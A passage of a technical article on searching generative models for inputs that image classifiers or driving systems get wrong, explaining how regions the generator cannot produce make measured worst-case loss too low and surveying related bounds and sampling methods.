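# How Gaps in Generative Models Hide Failures from Worst-Case Search

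## Searching a generative model for inputs that another model gets wrong

Robustness testing of a machine-learning model means searching for the inputs on which the model does worst, instead of averaging its accuracy over a fixed test set. The model may be an image classifier, a controller that steers a car, or a robot's policy (the rule that picks its next action). One common method uses a second neural network, a generative model, which has learned from real data to turn random numbers into new data of the same kind. The tester varies the random numbers and runs the first model on each generated input until that model makes a mistake.

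The generative model may never produce some kinds of real input, whatever numbers it is given. The search then skips those inputs without warning, and the tested model looks more robust than it is.

### Why small pixel changes are not enough

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the kind that made the subject famous. They took images that a network classified correctly and computed changes that a person could hardly see but that made the network misclassify them. An altered picture of a panda, for instance, still looks like a panda to a person, but the classifier labels it as a different animal.

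In much of the research that followed, the attacker receives a real image x and may replace it with any image x′ for which ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The bars stand for some measure of the size of the change, such as the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is a small number. This rule is convenient because a small enough change cannot alter what the picture shows, so the correct label stays the same. It is also artificial. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, calls it a toy game, useful for basic research and irrelevant to most practical purposes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a pirate who wants to stream a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or re-film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate visible changes.

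Ordinary variation in the world breaks the rule just as badly. Nearly every pixel of a street scene changes by a large amount at dusk, when rain starts, or when the camera turns a few degrees, though the street is the same. These images all lie far outside any small ε. The changes that fit inside it are mostly faint noise that no camera would record. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, checked this on letters from 1,000 fonts that they shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated, so they knew exactly which images their process could produce. Pixel attacks landed outside that set. The image in the set nearest to an attacked image was almost always the original letter, so the attacks had moved away from the realistic images by nearly the shortest route.

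A tester can specify realistic changes such as rotations with a formula, but changes in weather or facial features have no workable formula, as Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, therefore learned the set of permitted changes from data. They used photographs of the same scenes under different lighting to train a generative model to turn one version into another. The permitted changes were those the model could produce from a bounded range of input numbers.

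### How a generator turns numbers into data

A generator is a trained model that turns random numbers into synthetic data such as images. Its input is a list of numbers called a latent code, written z, and its output is the image G(z). The latent space is the set of all latent codes. Testers mostly use three generator designs, which Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compared under the same search procedure in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*.

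A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a code, with some randomness added, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that code. Training minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the difference between the original and rebuilt images. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of codes is from a simple reference such as the standard bell curve. This second term keeps the codes packed together smoothly, so a new code drawn from the bell curve should decode to a sensible image. After training, the decoder alone serves as the generator, but a tester can still use the encoder to get the code of a particular photograph.

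A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which maps a random code to an image, and a discriminator, which scores how real an image looks. The two networks are trained together, the discriminator to separate real images from generated ones and the generator to raise the discriminator's score for its output. A GAN has no encoder, and its generator never receives real images and learns only from the discriminator's scores. GAN images often look more realistic than those of a VAE, but training is less stable, and the generator may end up producing only a narrow range of images. Many GANs are conditional, meaning that they also take a label, so a tester can choose what the image should show, such as a seven or a pizza.

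A diffusion model is trained to reverse a fixed procedure that adds noise to a real image in many small steps until only noise remains. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise, which serves as the latent code, and removes the noise step by step. Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, does this on a compressed version of the image, guided by a text prompt, and then uses a decoder to convert the result to pixels.

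### The search, step by step

Write f for the tested model, the classifier, controller or policy whose robustness is in question, and y for the correct answer. The loss is a number that grows as the output of f moves away from y. The tester then tries to solve

maximise loss(f(G(z)), y) over all codes z in a permitted set Z.

In practice this comes down to a loop:

1. Choose a starting code, either at random or by encoding a real image that f handles correctly.
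2. Run the generator to get the image G(z).
3. Give the image to f and compute the loss.
4. Change the code so that the loss goes up, without leaving Z.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when f makes an error or the budget runs out.

Methods differ in step 4. If the tester can see inside f, the chain rule gives the direction that raises the loss for each number in the code, because the generator and the classifier are both differentiable. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses the decoder of Stable Diffusion in this way. A tester who sees only the outputs of f has to sample. Maryam and colleagues made 25 noisy variants of the starting code and scored each by the classifier's confidence in the correct class minus its highest confidence in any other, so a score below zero meant an error. They kept the ten variants with the lowest scores, recombined them in pairs, added fresh noise and repeated this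 for up to 250 rounds. They doubled the size of the noise whenever a round brought no improvement.

A person still needs to check any error found at step 5, because the generator may have caused it. Maryam and colleagues ran a diffusion-based search on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. With the larger of two step sizes, the search turned all 87 of its usable starting codes into misclassified images. Human assessors agreed that 54 of those images showed a recognisable object from one of the ten classes, but only 37 still showed the object that the label named. The other 17 showed an object from a different class, so the classifier may well have been right about them.

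The permitted set Z deserves more attention than it usually gets. Narrowing it can raise the failure rate while making the failures less varied, which a tester who tracks only the failure rate would miss. Stutz and colleagues used codes of ten numbers, kept every number between −2 and 2, and allowed each to move by at most 0.3 from its starting value. Other testers use truncation, which pulls every code w towards the average code w̄ by the rule w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), with ψ at most 1. This makes the images more realistic but less varied. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) measured both effects for GANs in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*. On CIFAR-10 without truncation, 275 starting codes yielded 13 failures that people confirmed as valid images. At ψ = 0.5, 118 starting codes yielded 16, but the average perceptual distance between the confirmed images fell from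 0.424 to 0.338.

### An early demonstration

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) counted any image as an adversarial example if people recognise what it shows and the classifier gets it wrong. They dropped the requirement that it resemble an existing image. They argued that an attacker who wants to fool a car could manufacture a new stop sign with a different font and size instead of putting stickers on an existing one.

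The generator was a conditional GAN with an auxiliary classifier, an extra network that predicts the label of each image. The search used gradient descent to minimize a loss with three parts. The main part fell as the tested classifier grew more confident in a wrong label. A penalty kept each number in the generator's input code close to a random starting value, since without it the search might have ended at the same image every time. The last part, used on some datasets, encouraged the auxiliary classifier to predict the original label, as a rough check that the image still matched that label. If the search found no error within a few hundred steps, it restarted from a new random code. Five crowd workers then labelled each image, and the majority vote was treated as the true label.

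Song and colleagues tested their search against the strongest defences of the day. Two classifiers of handwritten digits had mathematical proofs that pixel changes of up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could fool the first on at most 35% of images and the second on at most 5.8%. They generated 1,000 misclassified images for each digit, and the crowd workers read 86.6% of those for the first classifier and 88.8% of those for the second as the intended digit. The proofs remained valid because they covered only small changes to existing images, and the search generated new ones. Classifiers trained on pixel attacks did no better. The best published pixel attack on one such digit classifier succeeded 10.4% of the time, while the latent search succeeded 85.2% of the time.

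Those last two figures measure different things, so the gap between them is less clear than it looks. The pixel figure is the share of given images that an attack can cause the classifier to get wrong. The latent-search figure is the share of already misclassified images whose label people accept, and it leaves out how many attempts the search needed. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives a fairer comparison because it reports test accuracy under both kinds of attack. An on-manifold adversarial example is a realistic input that a tester finds by searching a model of the data and that the tested model gets wrong. (The manifold is the thin surface that realistic images occupy within the space of all possible pixel patterns.) A digit classifier trained on pixel attacks kept 95.5% accuracy against them but fell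 to 15.5% against a latent search. When trained on latent attacks instead, it had 96.8% accuracy against the latent search and 2.1% against pixel attacks. Training on one kind of attack gave almost no robustness to the other, so a tester who cares about realistic variation has to test for it directly.

### What the search can reach

One reason to test this way is that generated images can look more realistic than images with altered pixels. Song and colleagues enlarged a pixel attack until it caused errors in the 35% classifier about as often as their own method did. People could then pick the altered image out of a pair 92.9% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the generated images, where guessing would give 50%.

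Another reason is that a code can be much smaller than an image. In the comparison by Maryam and colleagues, the GAN for ImageNet photographs took a code of 128 numbers, while a photograph at their resolution has 150,528. But this depends on the generator, and their diffusion model used codes of 16,384 numbers for CIFAR-10, whose images contain only 3,072.

The main advantage is probably that nobody has to list the realistic inputs by hand. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) used a diffusion model to repaint the vehicle ahead in driving photographs, and the rule was that the car must not accelerate towards that vehicle. Repainting it blue, green or teal repeatedly led to failures, although teal was not on the initial list of colours. In pictures from Mars rovers, a dust storm made a rock detector fail. The available data contained no dust storms, but the diffusion model had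 learned what they look like from other images.

Suppose that a team wants to show that a driving system is safe on ordinary streets all year round. The target set is all the inputs for which the team claims robustness, so it includes snowy streets. The team trains a generator on street scenes and searches it for inputs that the driving system gets wrong. The search set is narrower than the target set because it holds only the inputs that the search can reach through the generator. Sun, rain, night and snow are modes, meaning clusters or kinds of data. If the generator draws the first three convincingly but never draws snow, it shows mode dropping, which means that it never or almost never produces some modes of its data. This can happen even when the training photographs included snow, because of how generators learn. The snowy streets then form a missing region, a part of the target set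 that lies outside the search set.

Suppose the driving system mistakes a snowbank for open road. No code produces a snowbank, so neither following gradients nor sampling can find this error. The search ends at a milder error, perhaps on a wet road at night, and the team records that as the worst-case loss, the largest error that the system makes on any input in the set. That number may be right for the search set, but the team's claim was about the target set, where the true worst case can be far higher.

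## How a missing region lowers the measured worst case

Call the target set T and the search set S. The two usually overlap without matching, which leaves three groups of inputs: realistic inputs that the generator can produce, realistic inputs that it can't (the missing region), and generated inputs that no camera would ever record. Write A for the tested model's largest loss in the overlap, B for its largest loss in the missing region, and C for its largest loss on the unrealistic inputs. The team with the driving system wants to know

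true worst case = max(A, B),

because every input in T lies either inside S or outside it, so the worst one must be in one of those two places. A search that works perfectly returns

measured worst case = max(A, C).

B does not appear in the second line at all.

Missing inputs can only lower the measured worst case and unrealistic inputs can only raise it, so the two errors can cancel. Suppose the largest loss is 0.3 on realistic inputs the generator can produce, 0.9 on snowy streets, which it can't produce, and 0.9 on a smeared image it produces that matches no real scene. The search returns 0.9, which is the correct worst case, but engineers who try to fix the failure it found will train the car on smeared images instead of snowy streets.

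People can remove the unrealistic inputs by checking each failure, as the assessors did for Maryam and colleagues. The worst remaining failure is at most A, which is at most the true worst case, so a checked search gives only a lower limit on the worst case. A confirmed failure is real whatever the generator leaves out, but finding no failures proves very little about T. Real searches also stall before they reach A, and more computing time helps with that shortfall but not with B.

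Because their attacks search only the changes that their generator can make, Wong and Kolter added a separate requirement that the set of those changes should contain a close match for each real changed image.

### Why nothing warns the tester

Two towns could test the same driving system with the same generator, search and random seeds. The generator covers everything that happens on the streets of the first town, where it never snows, but it doesn't cover the second town's snowy winters. Both searches go through the same codes, images and losses, so any number the tester computes from the run is the same in both towns. The measured worst-case loss is right for the first town but far too low for the second.

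That covers nearly everything testers report. An attack success rate is the fraction of starting codes that ended in an error. Human raters judge only images the generator produced. The loss curve is probably the most misleading, because it flattens as the search nears the maximum over S, which makes the search look finished. If ten restarts all end at the same loss, the tester has good evidence about the maximum over S but none about T.

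Generating more images doesn't help either. If 1% of real street scenes are snowy, the chance that 1,000 random photographs include no snow is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. But a million images from a generator that never produces snow will contain none. To tell the towns apart, the tester needs information from outside the generator, such as photographs taken in January.

### A worked example

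Let snow make up 1% of all street scenes, and let the generator drop it while reproducing the other 99% faithfully. The tested model errs on every snowy scene and on 0.5% of the rest. Its true average error is

0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 0.5% = 1.495%.

A tester who estimates the overall error rate from generated images gets 0.5%, about a third of the true rate, which is a bad estimate but perhaps not a disastrous one. Suppose the tester instead measures the error rate for each kind of scene and reports the highest. Sun, rain and night each have a measured rate of 0.5%, so the measured worst case is also 0.5%. The true worst case is 100%, which is 200 times higher.

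If the missing region holds a share p of the data, and the error rate is m inside it and e elsewhere, the measured average error rate is too low by p(m − e), which is at most p. If a team could establish that its generator misses only 1% of the data, adding one percentage point to the average would be enough to cover the gap. The shortfall in the worst-cluster error rate has no such limit because it does not depend on p. A missing region that holds one scene in a million can have an error rate of 100%.

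When the loss only records right or wrong, the largest loss on any single input is 1 if the model makes even one mistake. The model already gets 0.5% of ordinary streets wrong, so the snow doesn't change this maximum. It does change the quantities that people mostly care about, such as the error rate in the worst cluster, the share of starting images from which a search finds no failure, or a graded loss like how far the car drifts out of its lane.

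### When the gap is harmless

The example assumes that the tested model does badly in the region missing from the generator. If the model does no worse on snow than on the hardest ordinary street, so that B is no larger than A, the measured worst case is correct despite the gap.

If a target set is split into 100 equal clusters and the generator drops ten of them for reasons unrelated to the tested model, the model's worst cluster will be among the missing ones one time in ten. A good search will still find it the other nine times. Missing regions are therefore a much more serious problem if generators tend to drop the same data that other models get wrong.

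The most obvious possible explanation is that snow is rare. Training usually minimises an average over the data, so if 1% of the images show snow, they get 1% of the weight. A classifier that goes from getting every snow image wrong to getting every one right lowers its average error by only one percentage point, about as much as it would gain from a one-point improvement on all the other images. If the generator's training also weights images by how common they are, training pushes both models only weakly towards getting snow right.

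This is a reason to expect the overlap, not a measurement of it, and exceptions are easy to think of. A generator may fail to draw crowds because they are hard to draw, even though a classifier recognises them easily. A rare road sign in a plain bright colour may be easy for both. The link is much stronger when the two models learn from the same incomplete data.

### When one generator supplies the training data too

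Collecting photographs is expensive, so developers sometimes use a generator to enlarge a classifier's training set. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues did this in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) to make classifiers resist attacks that slightly change an image's pixels. They labelled the generated images with an ordinary classifier that had no special defences.

They proved that a robust classifier with unlimited capacity can do as well this way as if it had learned from the true distribution, provided that three conditions hold:

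- The ordinary classifier labels every realistic image correctly.
- The generator never produces an altered version of a realistic image, within attack range, that the ordinary classifier labels differently from the original.
- The generator gives some probability, however small, to every part of the realistic set.

For classifiers of limited capacity, the proof requires the generator's distribution to match the true one exactly, which is a stricter condition than the last two.

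A missing region breaks the coverage condition. The training images then contain no snow, so nothing in training pushes the classifier towards the right answer there. If the developers also test with the same generator, the test contains no snow either, so the gap that causes the failure also hides it. The classifier may still get snow right, because snowy streets resemble other streets in some ways, but the test can't show whether it does.

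An experiment by Gowal and colleagues shows how missing regions affect training. They treated images generated by one GAN, BigGAN, as the real data, so they knew the true distribution exactly. Of the training images, 99% were blurry pictures drawn from a simple bell curve fitted to each class. The other 1% came from BigGAN and covered anywhere from none to all ten of its classes. On 10,000 unseen BigGAN images, accuracy under attack rose as the training images covered more classes. Larger networks gained the most, and with all ten classes covered, the largest beat the smallest by 17.37 percentage points. The loss of accuracy from poor coverage was visible because the test images did not come from the same restricted mixture as the training images. Much of that loss would not have shown up in a test limited to the covered classes.

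They also compared real generators by drawing 10,000 images from each and counting how many of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images were the nearest match to at least one generated image. The share was 49.10% for a diffusion model, 48.29% for the GAN StyleGAN2, 39.06% for BigGAN and 33.76% for a VAE. The highest share that 10,000 independent draws can reach on average is about 63%, not 100%, because some draws will match the same test image.

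Classifiers trained with the help of these generators ranked in the same order, with 60.73%, 58.17%, 55.99% and 55.51% accuracy under attack. StyleGAN2 had the best score on the usual measure of image quality but came second. We can't conclude that coverage made the difference, because the four generators differ in many other ways and the top two are less than one point apart in coverage. Gowal and colleagues also warn that their measure of distance between images is inaccurate.

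Their main results avoid this problem because they mixed real photographs into the training data and measured accuracy on real test images. The danger is greatest for a team that has few real images and uses the generator for both training and testing.

### Does a nearby image do as well?

A sensible reply to all this is that the generator needn't produce every real input, as long as it produces something close. The reply has an exact form. Suppose that every input in T lies within a distance d of some input in S. Suppose also that the loss has a Lipschitz constant L, which means that moving an input by some distance changes the loss by at most L times that distance. Now take the input in T with the largest loss. Some generated input within d of it has a loss at most L × d lower, and the search can reach that one. So

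true worst case ≤ largest loss over S + L × d.

The argument is sound as long as both inputs have the same correct answer. If they don't, the loss can jump between them however close they are. Whether the argument is useful depends on how large L and d are.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measures the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference at any single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images from different classes are 0.212 apart, while the usual pixel attack changes an image by at most 0.031. Suppose a generator drops one class and reproduces the training images of the others exactly. Every training image in the dropped class is then at least 0.212 from anything in S. If an attack of size 0.031 can raise the loss from 0 to 1, L is at least 1/0.031, or about 32.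 The product of L and the distance is therefore at least 6.8, although the loss cannot exceed 1.

The same sum comes out no better on their other datasets:

| Dataset | Usual attack size | L is at least | Smallest distance between classes | L × d is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 10 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 32 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 32 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
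| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 200 | 0.180 | 36 |

(For the last two, the distances leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.)

For the bound to add no more than 0.1 to the measured worst case on CIFAR-10, d has to be at most 0.0031. That is less than one step of brightness in an ordinary image file (1/255, or 0.0039), so the generator would have to reproduce every real image exactly, which would make the bound unnecessary.

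A smoother classifier would have a smaller L. Yang and colleagues proved that when classes are this far apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and also resist any change of up to half the gap between classes. But they found that the training methods of the time fell well short of this. Their proof also bounds the slope only near the data, and a missing region may lie far from any image the developers have.

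Computing L exactly for a given network is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large networks, so people use upper and lower bounds. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked both for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. Their upper bound multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch its input, and their lower bound is the steepest slope at the images they sampled. The upper bound was larger by about 40 orders of magnitude.

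The lower limit is probably close to the true value. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the lower limit was 135.8 and the upper limit was 389.1, while a dense sample of the whole space gave 144.2. But a slope measured at available images isn't guaranteed to hold in a region that has none, so a tester who uses it has an estimate rather than a bound.

### What an average bound leaves open

In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) proved a bound on average robustness that needs no Lipschitz constant. Average robustness is the distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong, averaged over the distribution. The distance is zero if the classifier already gets the input itself wrong. The bound is easy to mistake for one on robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right under attack.

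The bound uses the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. Picture each distribution as a pile of sand. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance the sand has to travel, under the cheapest plan, to turn one pile into the other. Sehwag and colleagues compute it separately for each class and average the results according to how common the classes are. Call that number W. Their theorem is that

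|average robustness on real data − average robustness on generated data| ≤ W.

The proof pairs each real image with a generated image of the same class so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. Any image near the generated partner that fools the classifier also counts as an error for the real image. Its distance from the real image is at most its distance from the partner plus the distance between the partner and the real image. Averaging over all pairs gives one direction of the bound, and swapping the two distributions gives the other. For a given classifier, no better general bound is possible, because there is always a second distribution for which the two sides are equal.

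The theorem's guarantee about average robustness can hold even when the classifier fails on every image in a cluster the generator misses. Suppose a classifier's average robustness is 0.03 on generated images, roughly the size of a CIFAR-10 attack. The generator has dropped a cluster that holds 1% of the data, and filling the gap means moving 1% of the images by 0.2 each. Then W is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, and the theorem guarantees that the average on real data lies between 0.028 and 0.032. If the classifier's robustness is zero on the missing cluster and it does as well on the other real images as on the generated ones, the real average is 0.99 × 0.03 = 0.0297, which is within that range.

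One more step gives a bound on robust accuracy. If W is 0.002, at most 2% of real images can have a partner more than 0.1 away. So robust accuracy on real data against attacks of size 0.03 is at least the robust accuracy on generated data against attacks of size 0.13, minus two percentage points. For this bound to be useful, the classifier has to withstand attacks about four times the usual size, and the 2% of real images the bound leaves out could still be an entire cluster.

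The theorem also assumes that each class is equally common in the real and generated data, so it doesn't apply if the generator drops a whole class. W is also hard to estimate from samples. Sehwag and colleagues used a substitute based on how well a discriminator can tell real images from generated ones when an attacker may alter both. It predicted which generators would help most in robust training, while the standard image-quality score did not. But they proved only that W is at least four times this substitute, so a small value doesn't show that W is small.

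### Allowing for a shift in the distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation is a more cautious approach than trusting the generator's distribution P. The tester considers every distribution Q within some radius of P, a set called a ball, and computes the highest average loss under any of them. A tester who suspects that the generator is slightly wrong might try to cover the error by choosing a large enough radius, but whether this works depends on the distance measure used to define the ball.

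Many methods use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), the average under Q of log(Q(x)/P(x)). If the true distribution gives snow a probability of 1% and the generator gives it zero, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite, so no ball of finite radius contains a distribution that includes snow. Raising the radius only puts more weight on the worst outcomes the generator already produces. The Pearson chi-square divergence, which averages (Q(x)/P(x) − 1)² under P, has the same defect. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) raises this as a drawback when rare events matter, since such a ball can give weight only to outcomes already in the data.

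Other distances do allow weight in new places, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of the field, sets out. One way is to swap P and Q in the formula. Another is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. In the snow example, where the generator drops 1% of the data and otherwise gets the proportions right, these are the radii at which the ball first contains the true distribution:

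| Distance | Radius needed |
|---|---|
| KL(Q‖P) | no radius is enough |
| Pearson chi-square | no radius is enough |
| KL(P‖Q), the reverse form | about 0.01 |
| Neyman chi-square, the reverse of Pearson's | about 0.01 |
| Total variation | 0.01 |
| Wasserstein, with the snow 0.2 away | 0.002 |

According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, most published work on total variation adds a rule that Q may give weight only where P does. A tester who uses a standard method may therefore have a version that can't give the snow any weight.

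Without that rule, the price of covering the snow is easy to compute. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, give the worst average loss over a total variation ball of radius ε as

(1 − ε) × (average loss on the worst 1 − ε share of P) + ε × (largest possible loss).

The worst Q removes a share ε of the easiest inputs and puts the same weight on the hardest input anywhere. When the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the worst-case error is the measured error plus ε. With a measured error of 0.5% and an ε of 1%, that is 1.5%, just above the true 1.495%.

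Most of the information in the 1.5% figure came from the tester, who had to know that the missing share was 1%. The formula also adds the full 1% however the model performs in snow, because the model was never tested there. A model that drives perfectly in snow therefore gets the same 1.5% as one that fails every time. The result is also still an average, so it doesn't show the 100% error rate on snow.

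If the loss has no upper limit, the last term is infinite and the bound is uninformative. Chen and colleagues avoid this by using real data to mark out a region that holds nearly all of the true distribution. They take the largest loss only inside that region and separately bound what lies outside it. By their formula, certifying with 95% confidence that the region holds 99% of the distribution takes about 18,400 real data points, in addition to those used to set its shape.

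Wasserstein balls can also include distributions with snowy images, and they take account of how far away those images are. In a numerical test in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016), they gave more realistic worst cases than divergence balls did. With images, a radius of 0.002 is enough to include the true distribution, but it is also enough to move 6.7% of the images to a misclassified neighbour 0.03 away. The worst average error in the ball is then about 7.2%, nearly five times the true average error, and it comes from pixel noise instead of snow.

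Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, make this complaint more broadly, arguing that practical methods for Wasserstein balls let in many distributions that look nothing like the data. They propose varying the generator itself, by adjusting a diffusion model's weights so that its images raise the tested model's loss. The diffusion model must still reconstruct the original data to within a set error. They prove that this requirement bounds the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the altered generator may produce things that the data do not contain. In their experiments, models trained against such a generator performed better on shifted data than models trained with earlier methods. But the constraint only allows new regions and doesn't direct the generator to any particular one. If the data had no snow, nothing in the method favours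 adding it, and the generator will produce whatever else raises the loss.

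## Absent, rare and out-of-reach regions

A search may fail to find a snowy street for any of four reasons, and each calls for a different fix.

- The region is absent if no latent code produces an image in it.
- The region is rare if some codes produce it but a randomly drawn code almost never does.
- The region is out of reach if codes for it exist but lie outside the permitted set Z, or if the search runs out of time before it gets to them.
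- The region is unrecorded if the training data held no example of it, so that even a generator that matched its data perfectly would lack it.

An unrecorded region is usually absent too, although a generator can sometimes combine things that it learned separately.

| Why the search misses snow | Do more random draws help? | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Absent, though the data contain it | No | The generator: retrain it or use another design |
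| Rare | Yes, but it may take millions | The sampling: steer it towards unlikely images or follow a gradient |
| Out of reach | Only if time was the limit | The search: allow more codes or more steps |
| Unrecorded | No | The data: photograph snow, or use a generator with wider training data |

Retraining can make a large difference when the data already contain the missing kind of image. *PacGAN* (2017) tested this on images that stack three handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, which gives 1,000 possible combinations, or modes. A standard GAN, whose discriminator judged one image at a time, produced about 79 modes on average. When the discriminator judged two images at once, which made a lack of variety easier to detect, the GAN produced all 1,000 in every trial.

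*PacGAN* also formally defines a collapsed region as one that holds at least some chosen share of the real data and at most a smaller chosen share of the generated data. If the second share is zero, the definition covers only absent regions, while a small positive share includes rare ones as well. To find a failure in such a region, a worst-case search must try at least one image from it, or one so close that the tested model treats it the same way.

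### Why Gaussian noise does not settle the matter

Most generators draw their codes from a Gaussian distribution, which gives every part of the latent space a nonzero probability. One might therefore object that the generator never drops any image completely, since each has some chance of appearing.

Gaussian noise can produce any code, but an image can appear only if the generator maps some code to it. The objection confuses codes with images. A generator that drew the same sunny street for every code would also take Gaussian noise as input.

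*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) proves that a generator's images lie on surfaces with no more dimensions than its latent code. In the ImageNet GAN that Maryam and colleagues tested, the code is far shorter than the image, so the images occupy zero volume in pixel space. Full support in the latent space therefore doesn't guarantee full support over images. This doesn't prove that any realistic image is missing, because realistic images also occupy only a thin part of pixel space.

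Some generators give every possible image a positive probability density, but it can be tiny. In the usual description of a VAE, Gaussian noise is added to every pixel of the decoder's output. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and turning a summer street into a snowy one means raising 1,000 pixel values by at least 0.3 each. The noise would make that change about once in 10 to the power 2,870 draws. Testers normally leave out the noise and use the decoder's output unchanged. A diffusion model that works directly on pixels starts from as many random numbers as the image has values, so its outputs aren't confined to a lower-dimensional set of images, but it can also give some images tiny probabilities.

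Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, proved a bound that shows how tiny they can get in a GAN or the decoder of a VAE. Let L now stand for the generator's own Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the image moves when the code does. If half of the generated images fall in a region A, then the share that lies more than r away from A is at most

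1 − Φ(r/L),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard Gaussian number is below t. If every snowy street is at least 5L away from A, at most one image in 3.5 million shows snow. At 10L, a generator that made a million images a second would need about four billion years to produce one, on average. These are upper limits, and the true share may be zero.

### How many draws a rare region needs

If each draw lands in a region with probability p, then N independent draws include at least one hit with probability

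1 − (1 − p)^N.

When p is small, it takes about 3/p draws to have a 95% chance of hitting a region with probability p. A region with a probability of 1% takes 299 draws. One with a probability of one in a million takes about 3 million, or 35 days at one image per second.

Even when the generator produces a snowy image, the tested model may handle it correctly. If the model gets only a tenth of the snowy images wrong, the tester needs about 30 million draws for a 95% chance of seeing one of those errors.

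The p in this formula is the generator's probability, which may be far from the real one. If snow appears in 1% of real street photographs but only one in a million generated images, 299 random photographs are about as likely to include snow as 3 million generated images.

The formula also works in reverse. If N draws contain no hit, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N. The digit experiment in *PacGAN* counted modes in 26,000 generated images, so a mode that never appeared could still have had a probability of up to about 1 in 8,700, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the real data. The tester can't tell from the count whether such a mode is absent or only rare, though only a rare one would turn up in a longer run.

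### When following the gradient works better

Suppose snow appears whenever the first number in the code exceeds 4.75, which happens about once in a million random draws. If the loss rises steadily as that number grows, a search that starts at zero and raises it by 0.1 per step reaches snow in 48 steps.

That condition can easily fail. Light snow might make the driving system slow down and drive better, so that the loss falls before it rises and the search reverses direction. The loss may also be flat, as when a classifier is so certain of its answer that the gradient is too close to zero to guide the search. Or the search may find an error on a wet road first and stop there, as it does in the standard loop. Restarting from new random codes helps with some of these problems, but nearly all the new codes will also be far from the snow.

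Limits on the code can exclude a region even when the generator can draw it. Stutz and colleagues kept every number in the code between −2 and 2, and in this example a search within those limits would never find snow. Truncation has a similar effect. With ψ = 0.5, the first number in the original code would have to be above 9.5 to produce snow.

Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) give evidence in *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* that rare things can occupy small parts of the latent space. They asked Stable Diffusion for 100 images of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and checked the results with a classifier. For the rarest quarter of classes in Stable Diffusion's training data, only about half the images showed the right class. Many of these classes had thousands of training images, so the model had a chance to learn them.

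SeedSelect starts from random noise and uses gradients to adjust it until the resulting image resembles a few reference photographs, typically three to five. It measures resemblance by comparing the images' features in a separate recognition network and by comparing their compressed versions. Each image took one to four minutes, or seconds with a shortcut that reuses an earlier solution. Accuracy rose most clearly for the rare classes, which suggests that the model could already generate them.

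The result is of limited use for robustness testing. A class that comes out right half the time hardly needs a search, since ten random draws will include a correct image 99.9% of the time. More importantly, SeedSelect follows a gradient towards existing photographs. A tester who has photographs of snowbanks can run the driving system on them directly, then use SeedSelect to add variations. But if the tester doesn't know that snow is missing, the only gradient available is that of the tested model's loss, which may not lead to snow.

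Another approach, which needs no reference photographs, steers a diffusion model at each denoising step towards images to which the model assigns low probability. Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, point out that such methods search only among images that the generator can produce. They can therefore help with rare regions but not with absent ones. In addition, an image that is rare for the generator, such as a dog on a white background, may be ordinary in the world.

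Park and Um instead measure rarity with DINOv2, an image-recognition network trained on 142 million varied images. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 test images that were rarest by this measure, 60% were birds and 24% were planes, many of them ostriches and stealth aircraft. This gives a better idea of where to look. But the diffusion model is unchanged, so it must still be able to generate the images that the guidance steers it toward.

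Steering can also produce impossible results. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (2025) steered a diffusion model that plans routes through a maze. The steered model found alternative routes it otherwise missed, but it also produced impossible ones, which a separate correction step had to repair.

### Wong and Kolter's learned perturbation sets

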